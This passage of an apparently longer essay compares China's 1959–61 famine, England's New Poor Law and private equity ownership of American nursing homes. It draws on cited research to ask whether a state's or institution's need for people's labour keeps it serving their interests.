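| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Harvest after a 30 per cent fall | 140 | 84 |
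| Left after the fixed quota | 40 | 64 |
| Left if the state takes its usual share instead | 70 | 70 |

The two regions together still have 224 units, enough to feed everyone in them. But after the state takes its fixed quotas, the first region has only 40 and the second 64. The more productive region starves worse because its 30 per cent loss is 60 units, against 36 in the other, and the villagers in each region bear the whole loss. If the state had taken its usual share of the crop (half in the first region, a sixth in the second), each would have kept 70 units.

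If the government had waited for the harvest figures, it could have taken 40 units of grain from the first region and sent 16 of them to the second. Only 24 would have been left for the cities, which normally received 120, so they would have needed reserves or imports.

### False harvests

In June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan province announced a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons per hectare. Others soon claimed more, and by September someone in Guangdong claimed about 450 tons of rice per hectare. Officials called these records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. According to Fan and colleagues, Shandong overstated its 1958 harvest by 308 per cent and Sichuan by 100 per cent. The smallest overstatement among 22 provinces was Jilin's, at 13 per cent.

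The officials had good reason to exaggerate. Mao had spent the early months of 1958 attacking cautious colleagues, including his premier, Zhou Enlai. Provincial leaders who doubted the campaign lost their posts, and enthusiasts won promotion. The officials were trying to please one leader, like the Nazi agencies that competed to guess Hitler's wishes.

This was also an extreme case of Goodhart's law, since officials could raise reported yields much more easily than real ones and Beijing had no other way to check. Markets were closed, so rising prices could not warn of a shortage. Newspapers were printing claims of record harvests, known as "sputniks", and local statistical offices answered to the leaders whose claims they should have checked. Xue Muqiao, who directed the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the true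 figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

The leadership knew that the reports were exaggerated, but badly underestimated by how much. Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, allowed for false reporting and still told Mao that the 1958 harvest would be 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons. Mao worried about what to do with the expected surplus and proposed sowing less grain, and the sown area fell by about 10 per cent in 1959.

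In 1958 planners also began setting grain quotas from forecasts of the coming harvest, so inflated forecasts directly raised the quotas. *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2017) reports that the state collected 52 million tons of grain in 1958 and 64 million in 1959, when output fell by 15 per cent.

### Where people died

To estimate whether the countryside had enough food in 1959, Meng and colleagues used harvest figures that officials had corrected after Mao's death, covering 19 provinces with 77 per cent of China's population. They subtracted what the state collected and divided the rest among the rural population, which came to about 2,330 calories per person a day. They calculated that the population needed an average of about 1,870 for heavy work and healthy growth, and about 800 to stay alive. On these figures, the countryside as a whole had enough food,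 and people starved because it was unevenly distributed.

The 800-calorie threshold is doubtful, however. Kasahara and Li, using county records, find that death rates climbed steeply once average consumption fell below 1,800 calories. Both figures could be right, because some villages and families ate far less than their county's average. But the higher figure means that the countryside had a much smaller margin of safety than the 800-calorie threshold suggests.

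Meng and colleagues then compared harvests with deaths. They did not trust the harvest reports of the Leap years, so they estimated each province's crop from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors related to output in other years. In ordinary years, growing more grain per head made no clear difference to a province's death rate. During the famine, 10 per cent more grain went with roughly 1 per cent more deaths the following year. If people had starved because they were too poor to buy food, deaths would normally have been highest where the crop was smallest.

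The official death records may also be wrong. As a check, Meng and colleagues used the 1990 census to count surviving villagers from each birth year in 511 counties. People born around the famine years were scarcer where growing conditions were better, which fits the pattern in the provinces.

To estimate how many deaths the quota rule caused, they worked out the harvest planners would have expected in each province and subtracted the real one. Death rates rose with this gap. They calculate that the famine would have killed 32 to 43 per cent fewer people if the gap had been zero everywhere. They call the calculation crude, and it cannot distinguish deaths caused by over-collection from those caused by late relief. They also see signs of the same pattern in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, when some of the most productive regions suffered most.

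### Was the rule or the ruler to blame?

Fan and colleagues object that the procurement system was not always so rigid. After the floods of 1954, for example, the state cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent grain into the province. In every year between 1954 and 1962 except 1959 and 1960, procurement tended to fall where harvests fell. Fan and colleagues think leaders failed to adjust procurement in those two years because they did not know how bad conditions were.

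Their evidence is that the two levels of government behaved differently. The central government did not reduce the grain it took from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. But provincial officials there were already selling more grain back to villages in 1959, often from state granaries and without telling Beijing, so they evidently knew about the hunger.

This argument assumes that leaders in Beijing would have acted if they had known, which is part of what needs proving. A few local officials did report shortages in 1959, and the leadership told them to find their own solutions. At a party meeting in Lushan that year, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap and the false harvest reports. Meng and colleagues call him the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, though Fan and colleagues say his letter to Mao did not mention one. Mao purged Peng, and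 other officials learned not to make such criticisms, so the leaders were partly responsible for their own ignorance.

The county records partly reconcile the two accounts. Kasahara and Li find that in the Leap years procurement took more from productive counties, and responded less to the current harvest, than in other years. They estimate that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 29 per cent lower under the 1957 procurement policy, 46 per cent lower with the 1957 harvest, and 12 per cent lower with grain exports at their 1957 level. These effects overlap, so they cannot be added together. But the state had also fixed quotas in advance before 1958, without a famine on this scale. Quotas became so deadly when leaders took a much larger share of the crop and punished people for reporting bad news.

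Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in the harvest to excessive procurement and the diversion of resources from farming to industry. An earlier version of their study, *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001), records that the government recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities in 1958 alone. This planning failure accounts for much of the shortage but does not explain why the more productive regions suffered most.

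The evidence on officials' careers is weaker. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, argued that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee collected more grain than full members because they had more to gain from promotion. They attributed about 16 per cent of the deaths to this kind of radicalism. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, retested the claim by comparing officials ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership, and still found a difference. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the 2011 article, warned that errors may make the article's core findings unreliable and that the original data are no longer available. Ambition plausibly drove over-collection, as the sputniks also suggest, but the 16 per cent figure should carry little weight.

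Frank Dikötter, a historian who has worked in the party's archives, considers coercion the main cause. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010), an article for the International Herald Tribune, he calls the famine a direct result of forcing villagers into communes. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving and persecuted peasants who resisted grain procurement.

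Meng and colleagues find that measures of political zeal, such as the size of the 1957 purges, explain far less of the variation in deaths than productivity does. But those measures are crude and compare whole provinces, so they could easily miss what happened in a place like Xinyang. Coercion is also compatible with the quota as an explanation, since officials could hardly have collected a fixed quota from starving people without it.

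### Sen's argument about a free press

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. In a 1997 lecture, he cited China's famine as fitting this rule. He later wrote in *The Idea of Justice*, as quoted by ThePrint, that China had no parliament open to dissent, no opposition parties and no free press, so for three years nobody pressed the government to change course.

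A free press could have helped by telling leaders about the hunger and making it politically risky to ignore. China's leaders eventually changed course without elections or a free press, which suggests that information alone can have some effect, though here it came very late. The rule also has critics. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tests it against the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, under an elected government. Whether Bihar contradicts the rule depends largely on what counts as a substantial famine.

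### How the policy was reversed

The government took its first systematic measures in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. News of Xinyang reached Mao that October. He sent colleagues to inspect different parts of the country and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. In early 1961, Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area in Hunan and came back convinced that the harvest figures were false and the famine widespread.

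The leaders who had launched the Leap then undid most of it. They cut procurement, sent millions of workers back to the villages, and raised grain imports from about 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. China had exported 4.2 million tons of grain in 1959. Households could cook their own food again and grow sweet potatoes for themselves, and officials sometimes ignored black-market trading. Fan and colleagues estimate that excess deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961. This relief came about two years after famine had spread across the country.

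Planners kept fixed quotas but took much less grain. Procurement fell from almost 30 per cent of the national harvest in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965, and stayed below 20 per cent for the next two decades. In the worked example, halving the quotas would leave the two regions with 90 and 74 units after the bad harvest instead of 40 and 64. China has had no famine since, although its output has also never fallen as much as it did in 1959.

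### A state that needed its peasants

Kulveit and colleagues expect a state to stay aligned with people's interests if it needs their labour. China's leaders needed the peasants for food, exports and industrial growth, and relied on them as the party's main political support. The procurement policy aimed to leave peasants enough food to work. The famine happened anyway, so a state's need for people's labour is not enough to protect them.

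One reason is that the state's need for well-fed peasants became apparent only slowly. An and colleagues explain that underfed peasants grew less grain the following year, so starving them did hurt the state, but not until the next harvest. False reports then hid the damage for longer.

The peasants also could not turn the state's need for them into bargaining power, because they could not leave the commune, move to a city or sell their grain elsewhere. City workers were fewer, but the state gave them priority. Yang (2008), in *China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961*, names this urban bias as a main cause of the famine. When the government cut urban rations, it usually kept them above subsistence.

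The state needed peasants as a group, but this also gave it little reason to save any particular one. The old and the very young died at higher rates than adults of working age. This is only weak evidence that being useful protected people, because the old and the young die first in most famines.

The reversal gives the claim more support. The government sent workers home partly to rebuild an exhausted rural labour force, and Fan and colleagues argue that ignoring mass death among the party's own supporters would have been political suicide. A state that needed neither the peasants' work nor their support would have had fewer reasons to change course. It is hard to say how much these reasons mattered compared with the shock of what Liu and others saw in the villages.

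Automation could have helped or harmed these villagers. Satellites and sensors could now measure a harvest within weeks, which would remove the two-year delay. But better measurements would not have helped much when the leader purged the minister who told him the reports were false. The earliest relief came from provincial officials who quietly released grain from granaries they were supposed to guard for Beijing. An automated granary that reported every withdrawal would have made this much harder, unless someone had designed it to feed hungry villages before filling the quota.

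## England's New Poor Law and its repeal

In 1834 Parliament made public relief in England and Wales deliberately unpleasant, so that anyone who could find work would take it at whatever wage an employer offered. It repealed the last of that system only in 1948. The repeal was much slower than China's reversal and came mostly through elections and ordinary legislation, so it can help show whether voting protects people or whether, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, being needed protects them more.

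### Relief under the old law

From 1601 every parish, the smallest unit of local government, had to support residents who had no means of their own. Overseers collected a property tax called the poor rate and paid most of it out as "outdoor relief", help given to people in their own homes. Anyone the overseers turned away could appeal to a magistrate. In 1795 the overseer of Ardleigh in Essex noted in his accounts that he had paid John Lilly five shillings on a magistrate's order.

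Such a system could respond to individual cases, but it was also arbitrary. *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) reports that in 1832–33 a couple with three children could count on 5.6 shillings a week in the least generous parish and 13.8 in the most generous, when a labourer earned about 10. Parishes could also send poor newcomers back where they came from. According to the economic historian George Boyer, they used this power mainly against single women, older workers and men with large families.

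Some parishes also helped people who had jobs. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire guaranteed each household a minimum income that rose with the price of bread and family size. Critics later used "Speenhamland" as a name for nearly all relief to people fit to work.

Spending on relief rose from about 1 per cent of national income in 1750 to 2.7 per cent around 1819, according to estimates from Lindert's *Poor relief before the Welfare State* (1998), cited by Boyer. No other country in western Europe had such a rapid rise. In *Politics and Welfare*, Boyer attributes much of it to large grain farmers, who needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. They had up to six votes each in parish elections, and they used the poor rate to keep laid-off workers in the village until spring. Shopkeepers and small farmers who hired nobody thus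 paid part of the large farmers' wage bill.

Clark and Page doubt that this is the whole explanation, because town parishes in the south-east spent far more than those in the north, £0.78 a head compared with £0.25. They suspect that people in the south-east were more willing to pay for relief. Either way, the old law had faults, and reformers had good reasons to want uniform rules that local employers could not bend.

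### The new design

In 1832 the government appointed a Royal Commission on poor relief. The *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, written mainly by the economist Nassau Senior and the administrator Edwin Chadwick, charged that parishes were misusing the fund in ways "destructive to the morals of the most numerous class". Senior and Chadwick argued that a labourer who was sure of an income had no reason to work hard or save, and that his idleness would in time ruin the farmer and the landlord too. Much of this came from Thomas Malthus, who had argued since 1798 that relief encouraged the poor to have children they could not feed. Malthus wanted to abolish relief gradually, but Senior and Chadwick disagreed because they thought any civilised country must keep people from starving.

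Their solution was "less eligibility", the principle that life on relief must be worse than the life of the lowest-paid independent labourer. It had to be worse both "really" and "apparently", according to the passage reprinted by The Victorian Web. They proposed to help able-bodied people and their families only inside a workhouse, where the routine was monotonous and staff separated husbands from wives.

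This "workhouse test" also saved officials the trouble of judging each case. Under the old law, an overseer had to find out whether an applicant could get work. Now he could offer the workhouse and treat the answer as evidence, on the assumption that only someone in real need would accept. The test is a good example of Weber's calculable rule applied without regard for persons. Its serious flaw was that officials could not tell from a refusal whether the person had found a job or was going hungry at home, and the guardians' books showed the same saving in both cases.

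The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 set up a central board of three commissioners in London and left them to regulate outdoor relief. They grouped some 15,000 parishes into unions, each under a board of guardians, and by 1839 most rural unions had built or were building a workhouse. Local ratepayers elected the guardians, but large owners and occupiers had extra votes and magistrates sat on the boards automatically. Parliament created this bureaucracy, with its central office, written orders and standard test for relief, to make people depend on the labour market.

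### Polanyi's double movement

The best-known account of what followed is Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi, an Austro-Hungarian economic historian, argued that a self-regulating market has to treat labour as a commodity, something people produce for sale at a price that depends on supply and demand. He called this a fiction because labour is inseparable from the people who do it. A merchant can store unsold cloth until the price recovers, but workers who can't sell their labour still need to eat in the meantime.

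Polanyi dated England's competitive labour market to 1834, when Parliament removed the alternative to wages. He thought the cruelties of the new officials were minor compared with the effects of that market. If wages fell below what a family needed, or an industry moved away, nothing in the market would stop the damage. So the people harmed sought protection through factory laws, trade unions and social insurance. These measures made wages and workers less flexible, so the market worked less smoothly. Polanyi called this combination of an expanding market and a protective reaction the "double movement", and thought the strain between the two eventually helped bring about fascism.

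Polanyi thought that protection came from other groups as well as workers. Landowners backed some of it, and businesses wanted central banks to shield them from sudden falls in prices. He also thought that protection could fail to come. He wrote that the suffering was "unspeakable" where colonial powers imposed markets on people who could not pass protective laws of their own.

### What later research found

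Polanyi accepted the Commission's view that Speenhamland had degraded the rural poor, though he blamed the ban on trade unions for letting employers cut wages. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) argues that the Commission's evidence misled him. The Commission relied on hundreds of stories from parish officials, mostly clergymen, and its investigators rarely questioned anyone who received relief. The Victorian Web adds that a key survey question did not distinguish relief for the unemployed from allowances for large families.

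The bread scale was also rarer than the Commission implied. Block and Somers cite a study of 16 parishes in Berkshire, Speenhamland's county, that found none using it. Relief spending in the south-east fell almost as soon as wheat became cheaper, so it was not growing uncontrollably. Farm workers do not seem to have become idle, since English wheat output roughly doubled between 1811 and 1834 while the number of men in farming rose by about 8 per cent.

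Block and Somers think relief rose because rural families were losing other income. Village crafts were dying out, and grain prices collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars. They also blame the government's return to the gold standard at the pre-war value of the pound, which kept prices low and credit scarce. The effect of the gold standard is harder to establish, because it depends on how farming would have done under another policy.

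Clark and Page tested the Commission's case using farm rents. In parishes that had spent more than £0.60 a head, the reform cut average spending from £1.07 to £0.68, while spending elsewhere hardly changed. If relief had only moved money from landowners to the poor, rents should have risen by £1 for every £1 saved, since landowners ultimately bore most of the tax. If relief had also made workers lazy and discouraged investment, rents should have risen by more. If relief had been paying part of the farmers' wage bill, farmers would have had to raise wages, and rents should have risen by less.

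Their main estimate, from 2,207 rural parishes, is that rents rose by only about £0.25 for each £1 saved on relief. A boom in a nearby town might have both raised rents and reduced the need for relief, so they predicted each parish's cut from what it had spent before the reform. They also found no clear sign that people left the parishes with the deepest cuts, which would be expected if relief had been keeping surplus workers there. The published version, Clark and Page (2019), concludes there is no evidence of any of the alleged social costs.

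The rent estimate is imprecise. It rises to £1.04 without controls for county and farming conditions, and Clark and Page had to infer each parish's rents before 1834 from individual plots. Still, neither figure is evidence of the large waste that the Commission described.

These findings weaken Polanyi's chronology, because farmers were already competing for workers before 1834 and the labour market seems to have changed little afterwards. His claim that protection followed "almost instantly" is only partly right. Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833, a year before the emergence of the labour market that he thought had provoked such laws. The reaction against the new system of poor relief took about seventy years, and conditions worsened before it came.

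### How far practice followed the rule

Real relief spending per head fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841. As a share of national income, relief spending fell from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent in the same decade, and to 0.7 per cent by 1881. Yet in 1841 about 85 per cent of the people on relief were still living at home. Many were old or sick, and the Act was never meant to force them into workhouses, but guardians also kept giving relief at home to men who were fit to work.

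The central board tried to stop them with an 1844 order that banned outdoor relief to the able-bodied except in sickness or "sudden and urgent necessity". Some historians think guardians then recorded unemployed men as ill. Others believe the ban largely worked, since official figures show few unemployed men on outdoor relief by 1850. Boyer cites a study of three London parishes and six provincial towns around 1850, which found that most working-age men who got relief still received it outside the workhouse.

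This was street-level discretion on a large scale, and guardians did not have to be kind to use it. In 1842 relief in a workhouse cost 63 per cent more per person than relief at home, so guardians who evaded the order saved their voters money. In the industrial north, a slump could put thousands out of work at once, far more than any workhouse could hold. Opposition there delayed the new system for years in several towns.

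The Andover union in Hampshire was one of those that followed the rules strictly. Its guardians had stopped outdoor relief to the able-bodied, and they set workhouse inmates to crushing old bones for fertiliser. In 1845 a guardian named Hugh Mundy revealed that hungry men were fighting over the bones to eat the gristle and marrow. The workhouse master had been stealing food, so the rules were not solely to blame, but the guardians had seen little reason to check on a place that was supposed to be unpleasant. Newspapers took up the story and a parliamentary committee investigated. In 1847 Parliament replaced the three commissioners with a board whose president could sit in Parliament and answer for it. Public outrage on behalf of people who could not vote had ended the commission, but the workhouse test remained.

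Guardians enforced the rule most strictly in the 1870s. An Act of 1865 had spread the cost of relief across each union, so taxpayers in richer parishes were paying for the poor in others. Encouraged by the central government and the private Charity Organisation Society, guardians across the country cut outdoor relief even to widows and the old. The number of people receiving it fell by a third between 1871 and 1876.

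Officials took the falling number of people on relief as proof that the poor were becoming self-reliant. But Boyer reports that in York in 1900, 3,451 people received relief at some point in the year, while the social investigator Seebohm Rowntree counted 7,230 who could not afford basic necessities. Many poor people now went to great lengths to avoid applying. The 1601 law was meant to support people who had no means. For a large part of the poor, reducing the number on relief had replaced that purpose. The reformers of 1834 had wanted to deter applicants, but they had also promised to keep relieving the truly needy.

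### Why the need for labour protected workers so little

Employers in 1834 needed workers, just as Chinese planners needed peasants, and this gave labourers some protection. Under the old law, farmers kept labourers fed through the winter because they would need them at harvest. If Clark and Page are right, farmers also had to raise wages once relief fell. But they only had to provide enough to keep labourers from leaving the village.

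It guaranteed no more because, as in China, individual workers were easy to replace. The rural south had too many workers, and threshing machines were taking over winter work that had once made up as much as a quarter of the year's labour. Organising was still dangerous, even though Parliament had lifted the ban on trade unions in 1824. In March 1834 a court sentenced six farm workers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union.

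Rioting was also an unreliable way to apply pressure. In 1795, with revolution under way in France, magistrates responded to food riots with bread. But when labourers across the south smashed threshing machines in 1830, the unrest helped turn the propertied classes against the old relief system.

A more basic problem is that being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work on bad terms. Employers who need workers can offer better pay, or they can support laws that leave workers nowhere else to go. The workhouse test had that effect, so the need for labour was one reason for the harsh rule.

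### Votes and the slow reversal

Extending the vote did not always help the poor. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class, and the Parliament they elected passed the New Poor Law two years later. Most male householders in the towns got the vote in 1867, but the campaign against outdoor relief began a few years later. Guardians' elections still gave property owners extra votes, and anyone who took relief lost his vote for Parliament.

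In 1884 Parliament extended the vote to male householders in the countryside, raising the share of men who could vote to about 60 per cent. In 1886, shortly after unemployed men rioted in London's West End, the government urged towns to offer paid public work so that the unemployed could avoid "the stigma of pauperism". In 1894 Parliament abolished the extra votes in guardians' elections, the property qualification for guardians and the magistrates' automatic seats. Working men and more women then joined the boards.

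These new guardians kept using the workhouse, and the share of people on relief who lived in one rose from 26 per cent in 1896 to 35 per cent in 1911. Spending per head also rose, largely because the Poor Law provided more medical care. Elected guardians could make a workhouse kinder but could not easily change the national system.

The Liberal governments elected from 1906 changed the Poor Law by building separate schemes alongside it. They introduced free school meals in 1906, medical inspection of schoolchildren in 1907, pensions for poor people over 70 in 1908, and national insurance against sickness and unemployment in 1911. These schemes were as formal as the workhouse test. A pensioner who met the conditions on age and income could collect five shillings a week at a post office without applying to the Poor Law guardians. The calculable rule freed people from officials' moral judgment,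 although the first pensions Act excluded habitual idlers and, until 1911, people who had recently taken poor relief.

In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30, and stopped disqualifying people on relief. Mass unemployment soon followed, and the workhouse test collapsed. Between 1921 and 1923 the number of people on outdoor relief rose by 1,051,000, while the number in workhouses rose by only 21,000. Ministers still tried to limit what local voters could do. In 1926 they took powers to replace guardians who they thought were paying too much, and used these powers in West Ham and two other unions. Parliament abolished the boards of guardians in 1929 and repealed the remaining Poor Law in 1948, when the National Assistance Board took over relief for people not covered by social insurance.

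### What caused it

The causes are hard to separate because the electorate, the unions and public concern about poverty all grew in the same decades. Unions campaigned for pensions and helped to found the Labour Party, which won 29 seats in 1906. A Labour MP introduced the school meals bill. But the unions had influence partly because their members could vote. Unions and friendly societies (mutual insurance clubs) also sold sickness and funeral cover, and some of the societies at first saw state pensions as competition.

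The need for fit men mattered most for policy on children. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, army doctors rejected so many volunteers that the government set up a committee on "physical deterioration". In 1904 the committee recommended school meals and medical inspections. Moral opinion had also changed. Surveys like Rowntree's showed that low wages, illness and old age caused much of the poverty that Senior and Chadwick had blamed on relief.

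Evidence from other countries weakens the case that voting alone led to protective laws. Polanyi pointed out that western countries with very different politics adopted such laws at around the same time. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s under Bismarck, whom parliament could not remove, though he was trying to win workers away from a growing socialist party.

Still, the pension of 1908 is good evidence that people did not have to be useful to get protection. It went to people over 70, whom the army could not use and few employers wanted. Many were women, who could not yet vote for Parliament. But their sons could vote, and those sons were workers who would otherwise have had to support them.

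## Private equity owners in American nursing homes

Weber thought formal rationality was most complete in capital accounting, which measures a firm purely in money. He also noticed that the people who control a firm may be outsiders whose aims have nothing to do with what the firm does. In *Economy and Society* he called this a substantive irrationality that can accompany the most rational management.

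Private equity funds are outsiders of this kind. They buy whole companies to sell them at a profit a few years later. NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021) reports that firms owned by these funds held less than 1 per cent of American skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9 per cent in 2015.

### How a buyout works

In a leveraged buyout, the fund pays a small part of the price and borrows the rest, and the company it buys becomes responsible for the debt. Suppose a fund buys a chain of homes for $100 million, using $25 million of its investors' money and $75 million of loans. If it later sells the chain for $120 million and repays the loans, it has $45 million left. A 20 per cent rise in the price has given the investors an 80 per cent gain, before interest. If the chain is instead worth only $60 million, the investors lose their $25 million and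 the lenders lose $15 million.

The fund's managers usually keep about a fifth of any profit. They normally hold a company for three to seven years, so they have strong reasons to raise its value quickly. They can also take money out before they sell the company, either by charging it management fees or by selling its buildings and passing the proceeds to investors, which leaves the company paying rent for buildings it used to own.

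*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the largest of these deals. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's real estate for $6.1 billion. ManorCare eventually could not pay its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018. A Washington Post investigation found that care deteriorated after the property sale.

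### Why prices guide care poorly

In most trades, a firm that cuts quality loses customers and revenue. This feedback is much weaker for nursing homes because the government supplies about 75 per cent of their revenue. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, covers short stays after hospital treatment and pays roughly $515 a day. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, pays about $209 a day and funds most long stays. In the years Gupta and colleagues studied, neither programme's daily rate depended on the quality of care. Treating one more patient costs about $160 a day on average, so filling a bed makes money under either programme.

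Patients can do little to correct this. Many arrive straight from hospital, some have dementia, and about a third go to the nearest home. Earlier research found that published quality scores had little or no effect on which homes people chose. Nursing staff account for about half of operating costs, so an owner who needs to save money will probably try to cut staffing first. A fund that plans to sell soon has less reason to limit those cuts to protect the home's reputation than an owner who expects to run it for decades.

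### What happened to the patients

Gupta and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit homes, of which private equity firms bought 1,674 in 128 deals. They followed 4.2 million Medicare patients who began a first short stay between 2005 and 2016. About one in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

In a comparison of the same homes before and after a buyout, with other for-profit homes as a control, the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 per cent. But the homes had begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm.

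To avoid this problem, they relied on people's tendency to choose a nearby home, however ill they are. For each patient, they measured how much nearer the closest private equity home was than the closest other home. Among the half of patients for whom a private equity home was relatively near, 24 per cent went to one, compared with 4 per cent in the other half. The two halves were almost identical in age, sex and health, so if more people die in the half living relatively near private equity homes, the homes are the likely cause. In its simplest form, the method divides the difference in death rates by the difference in the share of patients who went to private equity homes.

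By this method, going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 11 per cent. That implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. Gupta and colleagues (2024) report the same 11 per cent in the version published in the Review of Financial Studies.

The estimate assumes that living near a private equity home affects survival only through the choice of home, which nobody can fully test. The funds preferred to buy larger, urban homes with lower ratings, so the result may not hold for other kinds. Patients least likely to choose a private equity home may have done slightly better in one, while those most likely to choose one fared worst.

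After buyouts, hours per patient-day fell by 3 per cent for nursing assistants, who help patients move and keep them clean, and rose by about 10 per cent for registered nurses, the most highly trained group. Managers may have wanted to protect the sickest patients, but registered nurses are also hard to cut because Medicare checks for them when it decides whether a home is eligible for payment.

The loss of staff explains only part of the deaths. Using earlier research on a Californian staffing law, Gupta and colleagues calculate that a cut of this size would raise mortality by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of their main estimate. They suspect that longer stays also harmed patients. Medicare pays the full cost of only the first 20 days. After buyouts, the homes kept patients longer if they would otherwise have had very short stays, but the number of stays beyond 35 days hardly changed.

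The evidence on antipsychotic use is weaker than the evidence on deaths. According to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, the 2021 version of the study found that going to a private equity home made a patient 50 per cent more likely to take antipsychotics, which doctors discourage for old people because they are linked to higher mortality. The main text of the 2023 revision does not include this result.

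### Where the money went

The distance method also shows that Medicare's bill for each stay rose by 8 per cent, despite the worse results. Yet the homes' net income did not change. After buyouts, their management fees rose by 5.7 per cent, their rent by 77 per cent and their interest payments by 224 per cent. These are all costs in a home's accounts, which on their own make the home look like a struggling business, but the fund receives the fees and the proceeds of selling the buildings as income.

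Constantine Yannelis, who co-wrote the study, told Quartz that private equity firms are often very good at optimising the businesses they own, but that the owner's interests differ from the patient's. Consistent with this, quality ratings and staffing fell most in homes bought by funds that specialised in health care, which presumably knew best how to save money.

This case resembles Weber's account of the market, in which a profit is no evidence that anyone's needs have been met. It is not goal displacement as Merton described it, because the funds wanted profit all along. The purpose that suffered was that of the taxpayers and families who thought they were paying for care.

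### Studies that found less harm

Several other studies found little or no damage. Gupta and colleagues cite Stevenson and Grabowski (2008), who found little connection between private equity ownership and changes in quality. Huang and Bowblis (2019) also used distance to study five chains in Ohio, and found little evidence of decline among long-stay residents. They did not examine deaths, and long-stay residents are a different group from Medicare's short-stay patients. Harrington and colleagues (2012) found more staffing deficiencies in private equity homes, but these predated the buyouts. Two studies found that private equity homes did as well as others or better during the Covid-19 pandemic.

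The national study's finding of harm to short-stay patients is more convincing than the earlier studies' finding of no harm, because it has better data and measures the most serious outcome. But it is still one study, and its result depends heavily on the distance method.

Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2020) found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong local competition and reduced it where they did not. This complicates the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that competition drives institutions away from human interests. Funds compete to produce returns for investors, which encourages cuts. But homes that compete for patients have a reason to hire staff if patients, or the hospitals that refer them, can tell which homes are better staffed.

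### Whether markets erode values

If markets also make people care less about others, the harm would be harder to correct, because managers and nurses would stop objecting to it. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether markets have this effect. As Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) recounts, they told participants that a healthy young mouse, with about two years to live, was in their care. Participants who decided alone could save the mouse or take 10 euros and have it killed, and about 46 per cent took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller could agree to split 20 euros and have the mouse killed. About 72 per cent of sellers would trade for 10 euros or less, and the share was about 76 per cent in a market with several buyers and sellers.

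The economists Breyer and Weimann replied in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2013) that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir ran a retest, *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), and pointed out that Falk and Szech's traders had made the decision repeatedly, while the people deciding alone had made it once. They found that repetition, rather than trading, accounted for the decline.

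For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 people. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved. In the competitive version, they could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. Four designs showed a clear negative effect and one a clear positive effect. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher showed no clear effect. Results varied so much between designs that a single experiment, including the one with the mice, is weak evidence about markets in general.

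Evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues asked people in 15 populations around the world to divide money with an anonymous stranger. Where people bought more of their food instead of growing or hunting it, they tended to offer fairer shares. People may have learned to deal fairly with strangers by trading in markets, or fair-minded communities may have found it easier to trade.

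None of these experiments lasted for years or involved a workplace where people could lose their jobs, so a long career under financial pressure might still change someone. But the nursing-home results could occur without any such change, because a manager who cares about patients as much as ever still has to pay the new rent.

### The federal staffing rule

In 2024 the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) tried to set a minimum staffing level for nearly all nursing homes, whoever owned them. The rule required a registered nurse on site at all times and at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, so a home with 100 residents would have needed about 43 eight-hour shifts a day. According to the Medicare Rights Center, researchers projected that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. Gupta and colleagues attribute about 1,900 deaths a year to private equity,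 so if both figures are roughly right, understaffing is a much larger problem than private equity.

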